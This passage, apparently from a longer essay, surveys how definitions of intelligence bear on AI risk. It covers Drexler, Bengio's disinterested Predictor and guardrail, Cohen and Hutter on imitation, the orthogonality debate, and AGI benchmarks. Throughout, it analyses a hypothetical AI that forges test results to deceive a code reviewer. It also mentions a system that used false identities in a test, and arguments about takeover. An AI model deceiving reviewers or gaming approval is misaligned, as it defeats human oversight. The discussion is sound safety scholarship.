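In Drexler's view, this separation gives people more ways to control powerful AI. A company could deploy a system that writes code well but can't learn new ways to pressure reviewers. This would help only if the system had no such skills when it was deployed, because preventing further learning doesn't remove what it has already learned.

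More broadly, Drexler proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services rather than as a mind. General intelligence would then be the service of developing new services. One system might design a translation program, another might test it and a third might look for faults, and none would need to improve itself or have goals for what happens after its task ends. These services would be built from predictive models. A self-driving car, for example, could use an extremely capable model of what people approve of to decide how to steer, while its passenger chose the destination.

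Drexler points out that the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem are very easy to meet, which seems to weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's appeal to it. A system that does nothing meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it has no chance to contradict itself. Drexler also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to support his own view, since the thesis allows a highly intelligent system to have the goal of translating one page and stopping.

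That is a sound argument about which systems are possible, but Drexler's picture has been less accurate as a prediction of what companies would build. He argued that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value over a set of services, yet developers have built them, including the system that used false identities in AISI's test.

Services can also be dishonest. Drexler warns that training an adviser to get good results favours manipulating the client's decisions. For example, an adviser that earns credit whenever its client's project succeeds can gain by talking the client into an easier project. He proposes judging advice by the results of each action, given that the client takes it. This rewards describing each option accurately and removes the incentive to push one of them. Even so, he expects that competition may favour systems with perversely appealing messages.

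### Where motives come from

The psychologist Steven Pinker uses the same separation to argue against fears that intelligent machines will want power. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, he says that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent and has to come from outside the system. A basketball strategy can be clever if you are trying to win and stupid if you are trying to lose. Natural selection gave people many goals, including comfort, status and power. Pinker thinks it is a mistake to assume that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", because the tool doesn't share that evolutionary history.

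In a later exchange, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, he adds that there would be little economic reason to copy a whole human being, including the wish to be famous or to prove pet ideas right.

Pinker defines intelligence as using information to attain a goal, which is closer to Legg and Hutter's definition than to Chollet's. He belongs in this section because he claims that goals come from outside intelligence. That claim is a good answer to anyone who thinks that solving problems produces a love of power, but it doesn't answer Bostrom, whose argument treats power as an instrumental goal and doesn't require the machine to enjoy it.

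Training can also supply goals from outside, including goals that nobody chose, especially if a system learns from the writing of people who have all the motives on Pinker's list. Pinker worries about some machines, such as those that people design to fool other people, but his argument is less reassuring about a machine that learns to fool people because doing so raised its score.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed building AI systems with goals and knowledge in separate parts. In his design, a cost module determines what the system tries to bring about or avoid, and a separate world model predicts what will happen. Engineers could then, in principle, improve the system's knowledge without changing its aims, or correct its aims without retraining everything else. The system would still be an agent. If its cost module penalised only the rejection of changes it proposed,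 a better model of whoever reviewed them would make it better at deception.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal and the research organisation LawZero, wants to build AI without goals. His group's first full proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), argues that powerful agents will tend to preserve themselves and compete with people, and that systems trained to imitate humans may inherit human faults. It recommends instead building a "Scientist AI", in which a world model would generate theories about what causes what and an inference machine would use them to answer questions. Such a system could also serve as a guardrail by checking the actions of AI systems that do have goals.

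Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how they would train the Predictor, the part of their system that answers questions. Before training, software would rewrite the data so that most text appeared as a record of someone saying something. This is meant to make the Predictor explain human motives without copying them. Suppose a contributor posts that a reviewer is holding everyone up. A system trained to continue human text might learn to write such posts. The Predictor would instead receive the fact that this contributor made this claim on this date. It would then have to estimate how likely the claim was to be true, and how likely other explanations were, such as that the contributor was angry or wanted to pressure the reviewer.

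Training would push the Predictor's answers towards the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, would suggest intermediate statements, much as a mathematician sketches a proof. The Predictor would estimate how likely each statement was to be true and combine these estimates.

The central rule is that training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. If it forecasts that a reviewer will reject a change, developers may not adjust it based on what the company does next. They may add the outcome to the data for a later training run, as one more fact to explain, but may not use it to choose between versions of the current Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor trained this way "disinterested". It could estimate how likely the reviewer was to fall for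 a forged test result, but would have no preference about whether anyone forged one.

Honesty here means that answers depend only on the data, the starting assumptions and the limits of the model, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong. A guardrail would compare the expected harm of releasing an answer with the expected harm of withholding it, and block the answer if the first exceeded the second by too much.

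The group also proves that the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of possible Predictors that are dangerous at any one level of performance on the training objective, before training has favoured any of them. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. With invented figures, if no more than one Predictor in a billion is dangerous at any level and training can multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance is at most one in a million.

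The inequality's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm on many separate questions, in a coordinated way, to get a harmful plan past the guardrail. Random errors would hardly ever do this. That seems plausible for elaborate plots, but less so for harm that takes only one or two bad answers, a case the argument excludes.

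The case for *C* is weaker. Training does not directly reward dangerous Predictors, but it might favour them by accident, for example if the same internal machinery made a Predictor both accurate and strategic. The paper gives reasons to expect little of this, and its theorem takes *C* as a condition.

They acknowledge other gaps. They list what the data-rewriting software must achieve but don't supply a finished method. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, people who misuse the Predictor or agents that someone builds around it. For example, a company could still ask the Predictor which of ten forged reports the reviewer would be most likely to believe. Unless the guardrail blocked the answer, the company would be using the Predictor's skill to pursue its own goal.

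### Does good prediction require steering?

Yudkowsky and Soares, who divide intelligence into prediction and steering, don't think anyone can build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that predicting well requires steering. To predict the physical world, you may have to discover the equations that govern it, which may take experiments. If you find halfway through building the apparatus that you need stronger magnets, you have to change your plan. Even someone who only thinks must decide which thoughts to think, in what order and with what tools. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a machine that predicts extremely well will have learned to organise its work around longer-term goals, and that training it to forecast better won't correct those goals.

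They are right that difficult prediction involves choices. Bengio's own design has an Explainer to choose which statements are worth considering. But choosing experiments raises different problems from choosing what to think about. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, so people, or separate software that they can inspect, would decide which experiments to run. Because the Predictor can't investigate, it has to stay uncertain wherever its data run out. The research project as a whole is also still directed at goals, even if the Predictor isn't.

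Choosing thoughts is harder to hand over to someone else. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, take up an argument about this that Yudkowsky made in 2008. They consider a system trained only to imitate people, and set out his argument in five steps:

1. Imitating people means predicting what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention.
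3. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is to predict accurately.
4. Most goals are best served by first taking control of humanity and its resources.
5. The part of the system that directs attention will realise this and do it.

Cohen and Hutter concentrate on the last two. Taking over the world might help with a long-term goal, but not with predicting someone's next action, because that prediction is due almost at once. Their main objection concerns how the attention-directing part would model the effects of its own choices. It could have a narrow model, in which a choice affects only the current computation, or a broad one, in which a choice changes the state of a real computer on Earth and, through it, the outside world. Both fit everything it has seen so far, because its choices have never had a visible effect outside before the computation finished. The narrow model is simpler,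 so a good reasoner would prefer it and would never consider taking control of anything.

Cohen and Hutter address the objection that a system able to predict people must already know a great deal about Earth, including the computer it runs on. They answer that this knowledge covers only what the computer actually does. To plan, the system would also need to know what would happen if it chose differently, which requires an extra rule connecting its possible choices to the world. They also consider whether an unusual computation could physically disturb something outside the machine. Engineers design computers to prevent this, so it is unlikely to happen by accident, and a system that believes the narrow model has no reason to try it.

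This reply is convincing against the claim that good prediction *must* lead to a bid for power, because steering one's own thoughts doesn't require any interest in steering other people. It is less convincing as a guarantee that good prediction won't lead to one, because nobody has measured how much complexity the extra rule would add for a system that has read thousands of books about computers. Michael Cohen is an author of both papers, so the reply also isn't independent support for Bengio's proposal.

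More importantly, it depends on the system having received no data about how its choices affect the outside world. A system that opens accounts, posts messages and receives replies gets such data constantly, and the narrow model would soon stop fitting it. Even without such tools, commercial chatbots may not meet this condition, because many developers train them further on people's ratings. Bengio and colleagues point out that this training rewards answers for their effect on the raters.

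Cohen and Hutter also argue more directly that imitators are safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a machine that did so would be a very bad imitation of one. This argument works well for extinction, which is their subject, but it doesn't address the reviewer's concern, because people flatter, lie and bully, and a faithful imitation of them would do so about as often.

Some people who accept the distinction between prediction and steering think prediction could improve a great deal while steering stays at or below the human level, because companies deliberately produced much of the recent growth in AI systems' ability to steer. They would aim for short-sighted systems that are superhuman at prediction in some areas, and would ask them limited questions, such as what results different approaches to building AI are likely to have. They don't expect such systems to invent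 something comparable to nuclear physics. This concedes part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since a system that is weak at steering would not solve the problems that most need experiments and long plans.

Even a predictor that controls only its own thinking can change the world through its answers. Suppose the company asks whether the reviewer will approve its change. If the forecast is no, the company gives up and the change is never approved, but if it is yes, the company keeps improving the change until the reviewer accepts it. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them, yet the choice determines what happens to the project. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the software around the Predictor, which must follow explicit rules that people can check. This makes the goal visible, but someone still has to choose it.

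## Intelligence as including good judgement about goals

Some philosophers and psychologists think that choosing goals well is part of intelligence. On their view, a system that efficiently pursues a foolish or cruel goal is skilful but not fully intelligent.

The main reason to count good judgement about goals as part of intelligence is that judging a goal takes much the same abilities as pursuing one. To decide whether a change to a program is worth making, a programmer has to predict its effects, notice what it would interfere with and compare it with the alternatives. We count these abilities as intelligence when the programmer uses them to get the change accepted, so it would be strange not to count them when the programmer uses them to judge whether it should be accepted.

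A system can also pursue a goal well but lose sight of its purpose. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out that an adult playing chess with a young child may let the child win, because the point is for both of them to enjoy the game. A program that easily beats the child plays better chess but doesn't serve that purpose. Likewise, software projects have reviewers to keep bad code out, so a system that gets approval by forging test results defeats the purpose of the review.

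If the company wanted working code, everyone can call the forgery a mistake, because forging results is a bad way to get it. The disagreement is about final goals. Suppose a system wants approval for its own sake, and forged results will win that approval without causing the system problems later. If intelligence includes judgement about goals, the system should still have seen that approval gained by forgery isn't worth having.

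Some evidence from people suggests that the two kinds of judgement go together. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung discusses Peter Railton's hypothesis that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. Railton bases this partly on cognitive deficits in psychopaths. Dung also mentions Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But scientists had other reasons to oppose a government that was dismissing their colleagues, and a machine wouldn't share their upbringing.

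### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon use this view to criticise a standard argument that AI could cause human extinction. They reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Superintelligent AI therefore threatens humanity's existence.

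They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually every domain of interest, which is a *general* sense of intelligence. His orthogonality thesis uses the word in an *instrumental* sense, for skill at finding means to given ends. The conclusion then doesn't follow, because the premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

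One repair is to use the general sense of intelligence throughout. Müller and Cannon think this makes the orthogonality thesis doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and give them up, so a system that exceeds people at nearly everything should be able to as well. A defender of the thesis would have to show that the system couldn't reflect on its goals, wouldn't bother to, would never revise them, or would revise them without acting differently. Müller and Cannon see no reason to assume that a superintelligent system wouldn't reflect on its goals, revise them and act on the result, since people sometimes do.

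The other way to repair the argument is to use the instrumental sense of intelligence throughout, but then it is unclear why the system would be dangerous. A chess program can beat every human and still have no information about the world beyond the board, including the fact that someone could switch it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that to threaten humanity, a machine would need something like the general's ability, and that an agent with this ability could also question its own goals.

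Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about extinction expect it to realise that it can't win if it is switched off, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary. By the same reasoning, a system that can work out which forgery a reviewer would believe should be able to consider whether it ought to deceive the reviewer.

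### Why reflection might change nothing

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the argument about extinction needs only instrumental intelligence. When the Go program takes its power supply into account, it is still looking for ways to win. He agrees that a superintelligent system could consider anything people can, including whether its goals are good, but argues that considering a goal doesn't give it a motive to adopt that goal.

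A system needs a standard to compare two goals, and Häggström says that standard is its present goal. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to produce paperclips considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be the one it already has. He allows for unusual exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the machine switched goals, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The machine would then adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

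Dung adds that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A system could write better ethics papers than any philosopher even if its only final goal were to make paperclips.

This reply works for a system that judges everything by one fixed goal, but it is a large assumption that an AI would work this way. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't recognise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, Häggström answered that a machine that switched goals for this reason had never had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

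People usually judge one goal by their other goals, and an AI system might do the same. If it wanted both to win approval and to be honest with the reviewer, reflection could lead it to abandon the forgery, but that would be because it already cared about honesty. A system that cared about approval and speed could reflect just as carefully and decide to forge the results. Müller and Cannon give good reasons to think that a generally intelligent system could question its goals, but not that it would end up with better ones.

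They also accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. For example, an AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to deceive a code reviewer.

### Sternberg's adaptive intelligence

The psychologist Robert Sternberg includes good goals in his definition of intelligence. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (2019), he observes that almost all definitions of intelligence involve adapting to the environment. Average IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, yet people have been changing the climate and polluting the air, and air pollution is linked to about 4.2 million deaths a year. Sternberg finds it paradoxical to call people intelligent for abilities they use to endanger their own species. He therefore proposes "adaptive intelligence", which by definition requires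 behaviour that helps the species or its genes survive.

A simpler description is that such people are intelligent but unwise. Sternberg himself has called them "smart fools", and the Association for Psychological Science's *The IQ of Smart Fools* gives the example of someone who studies environmental law only to advise polluters. He also tried adding wisdom to his theory of intelligence as one ability among several, but decided this didn't go far enough. Under that version, someone who designed a weapon that could destroy civilisation, made sure it worked and arranged its delivery would lose marks only for wisdom, and might still score quite well overall.

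In *Criterion-Referenced Assessment of Intelligence as Adaptation to the Environment*, Sternberg, Chowkase and colleagues (2022) shift the focus from survival to the common good. They distinguish practical intelligence, the ability to get whatever you want in life, from adaptive intelligence, which also includes trying to make the world better. They propose a test in which people suggest solutions to global problems, such as hunger, and experts rate the answers. A good answer would use ethical values to balance everyone's interests over the short and long term. By this standard, the system that forges test results has practical intelligence but lacks adaptive intelligence.

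Saying that the weapon designer lacks intelligence is mostly a choice of words, because no experiment could settle a disagreement over what "intelligence" covers. Sternberg and colleagues consider the objection that "adaptive competence" would be a better name. They reply that early researchers defined intelligence as adaptation to the environment, and that modern tests cover only a narrow set of mental skills. This supports including adaptation in the definition, but not the common good, since in biology cheating a rival can be adaptive if it leaves the cheat with more descendants. The biological argument also doesn't transfer easily to an AI system, which has no genes or species to preserve.

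Sternberg has a better answer to the complaint that he is bringing values into science. He points out that psychologists also made a value judgement when they decided that number puzzles and school grades were good signs of intelligence. This is a fair point, and it fits the idea that "intelligence" both describes and praises. But it shows only that the usual definition is a choice too, not that his own is a scientific finding.

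It would be a real finding if people who are good at getting what they want were also good at promoting the common good, but Sternberg's examples suggest that people often have one ability without the other. According to an article on his theory in Phi Delta Kappan, an education magazine, there is likely to be little transfer between the skills needed for ordinary intelligence tests and those needed for adaptive problems. If that is right, there is good reason to keep separate words for the two sets of skills.

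### Would understanding bring moral motivation?

Moral realists think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone believes or wants. If so, a cruel goal may rest on a mistake, and a more intelligent system may be more likely to discover that mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares say that learning more about the world corrects a system's predictions but not its goals. A realist can answer that the world includes moral facts, and that one of these may be that the reviewer's interests give the system a reason not to deceive them.

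Häggström points out that this isn't enough to make a superintelligent system good. The system must also be able to learn the moral truth, and knowing it must lead the system to act on it. He calls the full set of conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Moral internalism is the claim that moral judgements motivate. If it is false, a system could know that forging the results was wrong and have no motivation to avoid it.

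The moral truth would also have to forbid the deception. Häggström discusses Bostrom's example of a world where the true morality demands as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligent system that obeyed it might replace humans with matter arranged to feel pleasure more efficiently.

Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured internalism and 45% opposed it. He thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer specialists may accept both views than these figures suggest.

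Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or on which other motives can outweigh moral ones. A system might then have some motivation to be honest but a stronger one to gain approval.

Dung argues that even the strongest form of internalism wouldn't protect us. He considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory and may give excellent ethical advice, but feel no desire to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such people exist, but say that an amoralist who calls something wrong isn't making a genuine moral judgement. If an AI system says that deceiving the reviewer is wrong and then does it, the internalist will conclude that the system didn't really judge the deception wrong, but the reviewer will still have approved forged results.

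A realist could reply that the system has therefore failed to understand something, and is less intelligent for it. This position is consistent, but it makes caring about morality part of understanding morality. We then can't assume that a system will acquire this understanding just because it gets better at programming, physics or predicting what reviewers will believe.

### What would count as evidence

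If we call every manipulative system unintelligent, no experiment can prove us wrong. To test whether more intelligent systems choose better goals, researchers have to measure intelligence separately from goals, for example by how quickly a system learns unfamiliar tasks.

Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite growing evidence that more capable AI systems tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to safety training, in which developers reward answers that people approve of and look for and correct harmful behaviour. Highly capable systems without this training, or with its effects removed, don't show the same agreement.

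People's impressions are an even less reliable guide. Across nine studies with 3,895 participants, Myers and Everett found that people infer morality from intelligence. In two of the studies, participants rated an AI system, read that a breakthrough had rapidly made it more intelligent, and then rated it again. They rated it as more moral the second time, although they had learned nothing new about its values.

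A better experiment would compare systems of different ability whose developers had neither rewarded honesty nor punished deceit. Each would try to win a reviewer's approval in a closed test where forgery would work and nobody would find out. If intelligence improves goals, the more capable systems should more often refuse to forge. The secrecy matters because a system might otherwise be honest only to avoid getting caught. Railton thinks moral responsiveness may be hard to remove from a generally intelligent system without seriously damaging its other abilities. Researchers could test this by training an honest system to deceive and checking whether it gets worse at programming.

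Some existing evidence points the other way. Dung notes that developers can train systems to excel at earning almost any reward, however pointless. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to circle endlessly because this collects points. But those systems have narrow abilities, and Dung leaves open whether developers could train systems with much broader abilities on such a wide variety of rewards.

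Good behaviour produced by training doesn't settle whether intelligence includes good judgement about goals. Suppose developers reward a system for honesty, and it then refuses to forge test results. It may understand why deceiving the reviewer is wrong, or it may only have learned what earns rewards. Learning honesty through rewards doesn't rule out understanding, since children also learn it partly through praise and punishment. It would be more informative if developers rewarded a system for winning approval by any means, and it still became less willing to deceive as it grew more capable. Even then, it might have picked up its honesty from the human writing it learned from, in which people often condemn lying.

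## Intelligence as a set of separate abilities, social skill among them

Many psychologists, and some AI researchers, think a person or machine has a profile of abilities rather than a single amount of intelligence. An AI system might reason well about code and misread a code reviewer completely, yet still know which kind of message gets a change approved. One overall score wouldn't show these differences to a company deciding whether to let the system talk to reviewers.

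With a profile, we also don't have to choose the weights that can determine how systems rank in Legg and Hutter's formula. A profile shows separately how a system did at the puzzle and at the negotiation, so readers can weigh the two for their own purposes. If the system that forged test results is good at deceiving people and mediocre at programming, its profile can show both.

Dividing intelligence into several abilities is only worth doing if they vary separately. If everyone who was good at one were equally good at the rest, a single score would be just as informative.

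### Thorndike's three intelligences

In *Intelligence and Its Uses* (1920), the psychologist Edward Thorndike argued that a person has "varying amounts of different intelligences". He thought that distinguishing three was enough for practical purposes. Mechanical intelligence concerns things such as engines, boats and rivers, and abstract intelligence concerns words, numbers and scientific laws. Social intelligence is "the ability to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls".

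Thorndike added that social intelligence meant acting wisely in human relations, but he didn't limit it to honest people. He thought a successful politician would commonly have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man, but would need some further traits to make a good parish priest. He also listed honesty and loyalty among the qualities whose relation to intelligence psychologists could measure, so he treated them as separate from intelligence. Skill at managing people therefore seems to count as social intelligence whether or not the manager is honest.

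The definition combines understanding people with influencing them, but a person could have one ability without the other. A shy novelist may understand people very well but be bad at persuading them, while a salesman may persuade most customers by following a script without knowing why it works.

Thorndike thought that someone well above average in one of the three intelligences is usually above average in the others. Shakespeare did well in business and would probably have made a decent lawyer or navigator. But the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman because he can't handle people.

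Social intelligence was very hard to test. Thorndike suggested showing children photographs of faces and asking which lady was worried, but he doubted that pictures could replace real people, who react and give the child time to adapt. Later researchers were still relying on a 1926 test in the early 1960s. The Association for Psychological Science's *History, Her Story* describes their work as a largely mindless search for anything that correlated with the test. By 1960 most serious specialists in mental testing, including Thorndike's son Robert, had dismissed the subject.

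### Social ability in definitions of general AI

That history may help explain why social skill has such a small place in a prominent definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with about the breadth of human ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built mainly by factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which people's scores rise and fall together.

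Factor analysis can find only abilities that somebody has tested. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad abilities from the psychologist Kevin McGrew's account of the theory. The list includes smell, touch and the speed of bodily movements, but nothing specifically about dealing with people.

Hendrycks and colleagues score systems on ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. Theory of mind, which is part of reasoning, is worth 2%. One sample question describes a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside. Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the system must say whether she is likely to know about the mould. Other social abilities are spread across the domains, with cognitive empathy under common sense and recognition of facial emotions under describing images.

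All of these are ways of understanding people. The list doesn't include persuading, negotiating or deceiving, though it does include clear writing, which helps with all three. In principle, a system could score 100% without being able to persuade anyone, and skill at manipulation would not in itself raise its score.

The definition also barely covers goal pursuit. Planning is worth 1%, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the structure of the tests leaves out autonomous agency. It criticizes Hendrycks and colleagues for never stating whether performing well when prompted is enough.

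In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind researchers Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) give social ability a much larger place. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as memory and attention, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Social cognition covers reading social cues, theory of mind and social skills, which they list as cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. They include deception and persuasion while noting that both could count as harmful capabilities in some contexts. Shane Legg is a co-author, and his definition of intelligence with Hutter also counts any skill that helps an agent achieve its goals.

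Burnell and colleagues would score each faculty as the percentage of adults the system outperforms, in a sample with at least a secondary education. Suppose a system scores 80 for reading cues, theory of mind, cooperation, negotiation and persuasion, but 0 for deception because it can't deceive anyone. Its social cognition score, as a plain average of the six, would be about 67, compared with 80 for an otherwise identical system that also scores 80 for deception. The averaging method isn't fixed, so a tester could leave deception out.

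Burnell and colleagues expect that a significant weakness in any faculty would leave a system unable to do some things most people can do. A system that can't deceive would surely have this problem with playing poker and keeping a surprise party secret. It is less obvious that it would have this problem with getting code approved, and they say that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work.

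Burnell and colleagues treat propensities as a separate subject, so a high score for deception would mean that a system can deceive, not that it tends to. Hardly anyone could currently produce a trustworthy score. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of social cognition, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

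### Strange intelligence

Comparing machines with people makes a profile easy to read, but it assumes that a list of human abilities suits machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt this. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because they expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman performance in patterns people don't show, sometimes within a single subject.

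The argument against ranking all minds on one scale resembles the objection to Legg and Hutter's weights. A system might have an intelligence of 3.56 under one weighting of tasks and a very different figure under another that is just as plausible.

This problem is less serious when people take IQ tests, since someone who is good at the puzzles may also be good at other things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that any such correlation holds "in one species". A system with a different structure and history could excel at the puzzles and little else. They conclude that a high IQ score is no evidence that a machine has broad ability, and that a ridiculous mistake doesn't prove general stupidity.

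Image-recognition programs illustrate the second point. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program gives it a completely wrong label. Critics have concluded that the program never learned what the objects were. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found in 2019 that the programs respond consistently to real features of the data that people can't see. Optical illusions fool people just as reliably, but we don't take that as evidence that people can't see.

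By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't judge a system's ability to influence people by how socially skilled it seems. A system might make clumsy jokes and misjudge the mood of every conversation, yet be better than any person at finding which of a thousand phrasings will get someone to agree.

Figures from Hendrycks and colleagues fit this picture of uneven ability. They compared two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

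| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Total for all ten domains | 27% | 57% |

The total more than doubled, but the scores for two of these abilities didn't change. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories to a person with amnesia. They warn that a system with a total of 90% could still be badly impaired if its memory score were zero, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

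There is also evidence against treating these abilities as separate. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that many abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computation used to train them, so most abilities tend to improve together as systems get larger. But they can improve together without being a single ability, just as large cities have both more dentists and more violinists than small ones because they have more people.

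Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a similar objection to "g", the general factor that psychologists infer because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis can show that a single cause would explain this pattern, but other arrangements of causes might explain it equally well. Some researchers therefore use g only as a convenient summary of the scores.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and predict that people will keep some advantages for as long as AI systems are built differently from us, so a machine that beats us at virtually everything is unlikely. Their argument doesn't establish this, because a different design is a good reason to expect different weaknesses, but a machine could still be better than us even at its weakest ability.

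They also define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition without the weighted sum. If deceiving the reviewer achieves the system's goal, the deception shows intelligence of some kind by this definition, too. But they reject the inference that the system is therefore "smarter overall".

### Reading minds and scoring well on IQ tests

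In Reading the Mind in the Eyes, the most popular test of mind-reading in adults, people look at 36 photographs of eyes and pick the emotion in each from four options. *Enhancing the Prediction of Emotionally Intelligent Behavior* reports a correlation of 0.35 between scores on this test and verbal reasoning, which means that differences in verbal reasoning account for about 12% (0.35 squared) of the variation in Eyes test scores.

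The true link between reasoning and mind-reading could be weaker or stronger than this. Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015), in *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, found that scores on a short version of the test were strongly related to vocabulary but only moderately to cognitive empathy and the perception of emotions. Some people may do badly because they don't know the words, which would make mind-reading seem more closely tied to intelligence than it is.

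Measurement error has the opposite effect, because random error makes the observed correlation weaker than the real one. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites a review in which estimates of the Eyes test's internal consistency ranged from 0.17 to 0.96, with 57.9% of them below 0.70. If the reliability of the Eyes test were 0.6 and that of the reasoning test 0.8 (invented figures), an observed correlation of 0.35 would imply a correlation of 0.35 ÷ √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.5, between the underlying abilities.

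Rajkumar, Yovan and colleagues (2008), in *Can only intelligent children do mind reading*, used different tests on 105 children aged 8 to 11. After they controlled for other factors, mind-reading was significantly related to the social part of the intelligence test but not to general intelligence. However, with a sample this small, a simple comparison would miss a true correlation of 0.2 nearly half the time. Together, these results suggest that reasoning and mind-reading overlap in people but are far from identical.

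### Are manipulative people more intelligent?

Psychologists call narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to use other people) the "dark triad". Two opposing hypotheses link these traits to intelligence. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that highly intelligent people tend to exploit others, and the "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people turn to manipulation to make up for their lower intelligence.

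*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle et al., 2013), which combined 48 independent samples, found support for neither. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tools for better reasoning, reports that the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.03. The results varied somewhat with participants' age and sex, the type of sample and the intelligence test. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) identified 143 studies, and Clearer Thinking puts those correlations between −0.06 and 0.08. Even a correlation of 0.08 would account for less than 1% of the variation.

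Clearer Thinking also analysed its own sample of 701 people. Those with higher IQs were somewhat less narcissistic (a correlation of −0.20) and less sadistic (−0.24), but IQ had almost no correlation (−0.02) with Machiavellianism, the trait most relevant to the code reviewer.

This is good evidence that intelligent people are no more inclined to manipulate others. It doesn't show whether they are better at it when they try, because the dark triad describes personality, not skill. Two clever people might be equally convincing even if one lies constantly and the other never does.

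A study of skill would have to compare how well people influence others with how well they reason. Michels says there is almost no evidence even on how the dark traits relate to social intelligence. There is more evidence on emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise and handle emotions. *The Relationship between Emotional Intelligence and the Dark Triad Personality Traits* proposes that employers could use tests of it to screen out Machiavellian and psychopathic candidates, which would work only if such candidates tend to score badly. Low scores would not fit the popular image of the manipulator as an expert reader of feelings, though people can also influence others by frightening them.

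### Teaching children to lie

Correlations also can't show whether understanding minds causes people to deceive. In 2015 the psychologist Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues tested this with three-year-olds who had so far been unable to lie in a hiding game. They taught some of the children about mental states, including that people can have false beliefs, and taught the others about physical concepts. The children who had learned about minds began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted more than a month. The others were significantly less inclined to lie.

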